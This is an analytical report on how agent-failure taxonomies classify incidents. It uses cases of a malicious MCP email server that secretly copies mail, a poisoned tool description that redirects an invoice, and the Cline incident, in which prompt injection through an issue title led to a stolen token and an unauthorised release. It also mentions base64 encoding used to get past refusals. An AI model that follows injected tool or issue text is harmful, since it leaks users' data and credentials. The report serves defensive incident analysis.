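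The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the reporting duty doesn't directly cover importers and distributors, so NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page is too broad when it states that "all entities" must now report. Hogan Lovells also says that open-source stewards, such as foundations that support open-source projects, have narrower duties. They report exploited vulnerabilities only in products they help to develop, and severe incidents only if these affect the systems they provide for that development. The Act also exempts open-source software made outside commercial activity, as heise online's *EU directive* notes. The volunteer in the photograph example would normally have no duty to report, but the company selling the assistant could have one.

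A report under the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't establish who was at fault. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period, so a manufacturer may have to send its first warning long before anyone has tested the component in a clean copy of the system.

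## How root-cause taxonomies classify these failures

After finding out what went wrong, investigators usually assign the failure to a category. A failure taxonomy defines these categories so that different people can label similar failures the same way and count them. If most failures have the same label, developers will probably work on that problem first, so a badly chosen label can lead them to fix the wrong part.

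Three cases show how well a taxonomy handles outside components. The altered postmark-mcp server caused harm through its code. The hypothetical calendar server had a hostile instruction in its description. In the Cline case, several causes probably formed a chain.

### What the taxonomies sort

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, covers failures by groups of agents working on a shared task. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from 150 recorded runs that six experts read closely. They then had a language model label 1,642 runs from seven systems. MAST lists failure modes, which are not necessarily causes.

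Ezell and colleagues wrote their list for incident investigators and based it on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers how to run and repair agents, divides causes by which team would fix them. Shah and colleagues sorted faults that developers had already reported and fixed.

Microsoft published a taxonomy in April 2025 to help engineers and security testers anticipate failures. The company added seven categories in 2026, after a year of attacking deployed agents to find their weaknesses. The AI Incident Database classifies events reported in the press.

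| Taxonomy | Main categories |
|---|---|
| MAST | System design issues (5 modes, such as disobeying the task specification or repeating steps); misalignment between agents (6 modes, such as task derailment or withholding information); task verification (3 modes, such as stopping too early or checking incorrectly) |
| Ezell and colleagues | System factors (training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding); contextual factors (task definition, tools, information); cognitive errors (observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution) |
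| AgentOps survey | System-centric, model-centric and orchestration-centric causes |
| Shah and colleagues | Four places where faults occur (reasoning and control; context and memory; tools and integration; infrastructure), 12 symptoms and 12 root causes |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Security or safety failures, each either new with agents or already known from other AI systems |
| Microsoft, 2026 additions | Agentic supply chain compromise; goal hijacking; inter-agent trust escalation; visual attacks on agents that use a screen; session context contamination; MCP and plugin abuse; disclosure of an agent's capabilities or architecture |
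| AI Incident Database | Sector, risk domain, type of harm, stage of development or use, and technical cause |

"Scaffolding" here is roughly what this comparison calls the harness. The AgentOps survey uses "orchestration" to mean the instructions and control logic that connect the model to everything else.

### Where the three cases fall

None of the taxonomies has a good place for all three cases:

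| Taxonomy | postmark-mcp | Poisoned tool description | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Not a failure, because the email arrived | Task derailment, or disobeying the task specification | The same labels for the bug-report agent; none for the token |
| Ezell and colleagues | A tool that doesn't work as intended | Prompt injection in a tool's instructions, weak scaffolding and a decision-making error | Prompt injection, excessive tool access and a decision-making error; no factor for the token |
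| AgentOps survey | System-centric | System-centric and model-centric | All three |
| Shah and colleagues | No good fit; dependency drift is nearest | No root cause; "agent behaviour anomalies" as a symptom | No good fit; credential misconfiguration is nearest |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Probably function compromise | Prompt injection through outside content | The same, for the first link only |
| Microsoft, 2026 additions | Outside the supply-chain category as worded; perhaps MCP and plugin abuse | Supply chain compromise, and MCP and plugin abuse | No new category for the stolen token or the release |
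| AI Incident Database | A security harm, with whatever cause the press reports | Possibly just a misdirected invoice | A security harm through an exploited workflow |

The poor fits have four different explanations, and each could lead a developer to the wrong repair.

### No category for the component

In MAST, Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run in which the agents don't achieve the task's objectives. The postmark-mcp theft falls outside that definition because the client received the right email, even though a copy also went to an extra recipient. An investigator who insisted on a MAST label might choose "no or incomplete verification". That would suggest having the agent check its work, but the agent had no record of the extra recipient to check.

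MAST also has nowhere to record a tool's contribution to an ordinary failure. In one of its published examples, a supervising agent asked a second agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. According to the service's documentation, the username was a phone number, but the second agent didn't pass this on. The login failed repeatedly, and the run was labelled "information withholding". The label is fair because the agent had the documentation, but the service had replied only "Invalid credentials". A message giving the required username format would probably have solved the problem.

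The gap reflects the runs that Cemri and colleagues used to build the list. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in those runs shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It has a separate taxonomy for agents that keep private information from each other, and some of its failure modes have no MAST equivalent because they arise only between agents with separate owners. A third-party tool server also has a separate owner, so it's not surprising that MAST has no category for a dishonest one. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete.

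Shah and colleagues criticise the MAST study for not linking failures to the parts of a system. Their own 12 root causes do make that link, but none of them is an attack. "Dependency drift" resembles the postmark-mcp case in that the harm came with an update, but drift is usually repaired by making two pieces of software compatible again, and the altered server was already compatible. "Credential misconfiguration" covers credentials that are missing, invalid or too limited to work. Cline had the opposite problem, a token that still worked after the team thought they had revoked it.

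Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. This is good evidence that it covers bugs developers notice, but weaker evidence that it covers thefts that leave the agent working normally, because a developer may have experienced one without knowing.

Microsoft added a supply-chain category to its taxonomy, but the wording leaves out attacks that steal through code alone. Microsoft contrasts traditional supply-chain compromise, which delivers malicious code, with the new category, in which a component "injects natural-language instructions that alter agent behavior without touching any binary". A poisoned tool description fits this exactly, but the postmark-mcp server and the malicious versions of agent-framework and LiteLLM do not.

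Microsoft's reasons for the revision are broader than this definition. They include 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace. Some of these were credential stealers posing as trading bots, and a credential stealer is malicious code regardless of the text used to persuade someone to install it.

Microsoft's advice also covers more than its definition. The company recommends listing code dependencies along with plugins and tool descriptions, and verifying the origin of tool servers before installing them. That check would have exposed postmark-mcp as an imitation. Two other recommendations, scanning descriptions for hidden instructions and pinning tool definitions while monitoring them for changes, would not have detected a theft that changed only the code.

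The narrow definition makes sense in a list of dangers that agents have added to ordinary software, because security teams already have categories for malicious packages. It causes trouble when a company uses this list alone to classify its incidents. For example, a company that filed postmark-mcp under agentic supply chain compromise might look for a hostile instruction that never existed. OWASP, a security non-profit, lists ten risks for agentic applications, and its supply-chain entry is broader and covers malicious or altered third-party tools.

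### A model error where there was none

Ezell and colleagues describe cognitive errors as the factors closest to an incident, with system and contextual factors behind them. This order fits a case in which an agent follows instructions on a web page and sends private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, the harness's failure to filter it is a system factor, and the model's acting on the instructions is the cognitive error.

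The framework fits postmark-mcp badly because the altered tool caused the harm without any cognitive error by the model. An investigator working backwards from the theft might still look for one. The framework's detailed list includes drawing conclusions from misleading information, and the model did conclude from the server's reply that only the client had received the email. But nothing in the reply indicated otherwise. Calling this an error would suggest training the model to distrust every report of success, which would make it less useful without revealing the hidden recipient.

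The framework doesn't require this mistake. Ezell and colleagues define a cognitive error as a flaw that causes the agent to fail at its intended task, and here the agent performed its task. An investigator can therefore leave the cognitive category empty and record only that the tool didn't work as intended and that the agent couldn't see what the tool was doing, both of which are on the framework's list of tool problems. A reporting form based on the framework should allow "none" as an answer in each category.

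The AgentOps survey puts outside dependencies under system-centric causes, so investigators do not have to invent a model error to classify these failures. But its search for a cause starts with an alert about an anomaly, which Wang and colleagues define as something that interrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. The altered email server did neither, so its theft might never have triggered an investigation in which someone could apply the correct category.

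### One cause for a chain

Wang and colleagues write that any agent failure belongs to one of their three categories, which they call "orthogonal and comprehensive". But the Cline incident involved all three. Cline's shared cache and surviving token were system-centric problems. Claude followed text in an issue title, which was a model-centric problem. The decision to put that title into the model's instructions and let the model run commands was orchestration-centric.

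The survey links each category to a team, so the choice determines who gets the work:

| Label for Cline | Who would get the work | Repair it suggests | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-centric | Operations engineers | Replace the token and separate the cache | A bug-report agent that strangers can command |
| Model-centric | Machine-learning engineers | Use a model that resists injected text better | The token and the agent's permissions |
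| Orchestration-centric | The agent's developers | Limit the agent to reading and labelling issues | A stolen token that still works |

The model-centric label is especially awkward here because Anthropic trained Claude. Cline's developers could choose another model or report the problem, but they couldn't retrain Claude.

The survey's table of causes doesn't treat the categories as exclusive. For security failures, it lists compromised tools, including tool poisoning, as system-centric and a model's susceptibility to prompt injection as model-centric. An attack through a poisoned tool description needs both to succeed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one kind of anomaly rarely has a single root cause. Their categories work better as questions to ask about each failure than as a list from which an investigator must choose one.

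Ezell and colleagues handle chains better because they expect several factors to contribute and let some factors belong to more than one category. They advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a correction. For Cline, an investigator could record the injected text, the excessive tool access, the weak scaffolding and the model's decision together.

Even so, some of Cline's most important mistakes have no obvious place in their list. Nobody acted on Khan's reports for five weeks, and then someone deleted the wrong token. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Unanswered security reports would fit under the first or second level, and deleting the wrong token would be an unsafe act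 by a person. The agent framework adapts this approach to the agent's own behaviour, so it largely leaves out the people running the project.

Another way to avoid choosing one cause is to record the sequence of events, as MITRE ATLAS does in nine steps for postmark-mcp. The same format could list Cline's injected issue, altered cache, stolen token and unauthorised release as separate steps, and mark which were only inferred. It wouldn't determine which step to correct first, but the other steps would stay on record after that decision.

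### An attack filed under its symptom

Labelling a failure by the agent's behaviour can hide the attack that caused it. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring groups of agents, maps indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text arrives in material the agent reads, to five of MAST's failure modes: disobeying the task specification, conversation reset, task derailment, information withholding and ignoring another agent's input. It also maps direct prompt injection, poisoned memory and hallucination, in which a model invents something without any attacker, to task derailment.

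Labelling failures by behaviour is reasonable for a monitor, which has to raise an alarm before anyone knows the cause, but the labels become misleading if someone later counts them as causes. For example, an agent that sends an invoice to the wrong address has derailed, whether a poisoned tool description caused the error or the agent made up the address. The company should remove the tool server in the first case and improve or replace the model in the second, but a report that listed both as task derailments would give it no reason to treat them differently.

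Cemri and colleagues note that similar behaviour, such as missing information, can have different root causes, and give this as a reason for defining many narrow failure modes. Their annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, but that score only measures whether people chose the same label after reading the same run. If the run contained no evidence of an altered tool, the annotators could all agree on the behaviour and miss the cause.

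The AI Incident Database relies on less evidence. According to Ezell and colleagues, it takes incidents from news articles and assigns technical causes using public information. For example, it attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias". More detailed records could have shown whether, say, the instructions given to the people rating the chatbot's answers had biased its training.

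Ezell and colleagues also give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, but a broad taxonomy could assign both the same type of harm and the same technical cause. The cause of a misdirected invoice could be obscured in a similar way. If a newspaper reported only that an AI assistant had sent the invoice to a stranger, a database editor would have no evidence for blaming the calendar server and would probably record a model error.

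### The case for model-centred categories

Model-centred categories suit developers who can change only the model. A company that trains models can't uninstall a malicious server from a customer's laptop or revoke another company's npm token, but it can change how the model responds to hostile text. To do that, it needs to know whether the model overlooked the user's instruction, misunderstood it, or noticed the conflict and gave priority to the tool's text. The four kinds of cognitive error help separate these possibilities, which may need different training.

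The categories can also connect incidents that look unrelated. Ezell and colleagues describe models that refuse a harmful request in plain text but comply when it is encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Other models succeed at a task in English but fail at it in another language. In both cases, the model responds differently to the same meaning in a different form. A taxonomy that recorded only the outside source of the text could miss this pattern.

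Text-route attacks do depend on the model; Shaikh and Montaruli found wide differences between models in their tests. A taxonomy that put all such attacks under "malicious tool" would hide a difference that matters to anyone choosing a model.

The main frameworks attribute failures to the model less readily than their labels may suggest. Ezell and colleagues list tools that malfunction, that the agent can't monitor, or whose descriptions contain prompt injections. Wang and colleagues warn teams against blaming the model before ruling out bad data or a flawed prompt. Cemri and colleagues say that "disobeying the task specification" can result from the system's design, an unclear user request, or a limit of the model.

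Cemri and colleagues supported their emphasis on design with experiments on ChatDev, a group of agents that play roles in a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4% with the same model and user request. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. They expect that better models alone won't remove all the failures in MAST.

This defence doesn't apply to most code-route attacks. When a package steals keys as Python starts, the theft involves no model behaviour that the developer could improve. A taxonomy for such cases needs a category for compromised components, even if its main readers train models.

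### How the label changes the count

Shah and colleagues' published counts show how much a model's apparent share of failures depends on the category. Their faults have separate labels for location, symptom and root cause, and each set includes something that a reader could take to mean "the model". The totals below are the sums of each set, which fall slightly short of the 385 faults in the sample:

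| What a reader might count as a model failure | Calculation | Share | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in "agent reasoning and control" | 86 ÷ 370 | 23% | Change the control logic, the prompts or the model |
| Within that group, an "LLM interaction fault" | 48 ÷ 370 | 13% | Correct the model's settings or the code that calls it |
| A root cause of "model interface instability" | 42 ÷ 361 | 12% | Update the code when the vendor changes its service |
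| A symptom of "LLM interaction errors" | 22 ÷ 352 | 6% | Find out why requests to the model fail |

The highest share is nearly four times the lowest, although the sample is the same. None of the rows measures how often a model reasoned badly. The 86 faults in the first row include a program that looked for a settings file in the wrong place and tests that broke after OpenAI changed its API. The study's 23% figure therefore doesn't mean that models caused 23% of agent failures.

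The category "system design" can be just as misleading. When Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT, another simulated software company, it had 39% fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system's design was the same in both tests, so the number of these failures depended partly on the model.

Attacks make the difference larger. Suppose a company records ten failures in a year. In four, a tool server secretly copied data during an ordinary call. In another four, the model followed a poisoned tool description. In the last two, the model simply chose the wrong client from a correct list. The company could count model failures in several ways:

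| Rule for calling something a model failure | Count | Share | Likely repair | What the repair would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action came just before the harm | 10 of 10 | 100% | Replace the model | The four servers that copy data, and the four poisoned descriptions for other users |
| A model that made no mistakes would have prevented it | 6 of 10 | 60% | Train or choose a more resistant model | The four servers that copy data |
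| The model is the part most in need of correction | 2 of 10 | 20% | Remove the eight servers and change how staff approve new ones | The two wrong clients |

If the company followed MAST and counted only failed tasks, its record would omit the four secret copies. The remaining six would all have labels that describe an agent's behaviour, so the model would seem to be involved in every failure.

The 60% figure is useful to the company that trains the model, because it shows how many of these harms better training might prevent. The 20% figure is more useful to the company running the agent, because eight of its ten failures came from servers the company can remove. Both figures are hard to interpret unless the report also states the rule used to classify the failures.
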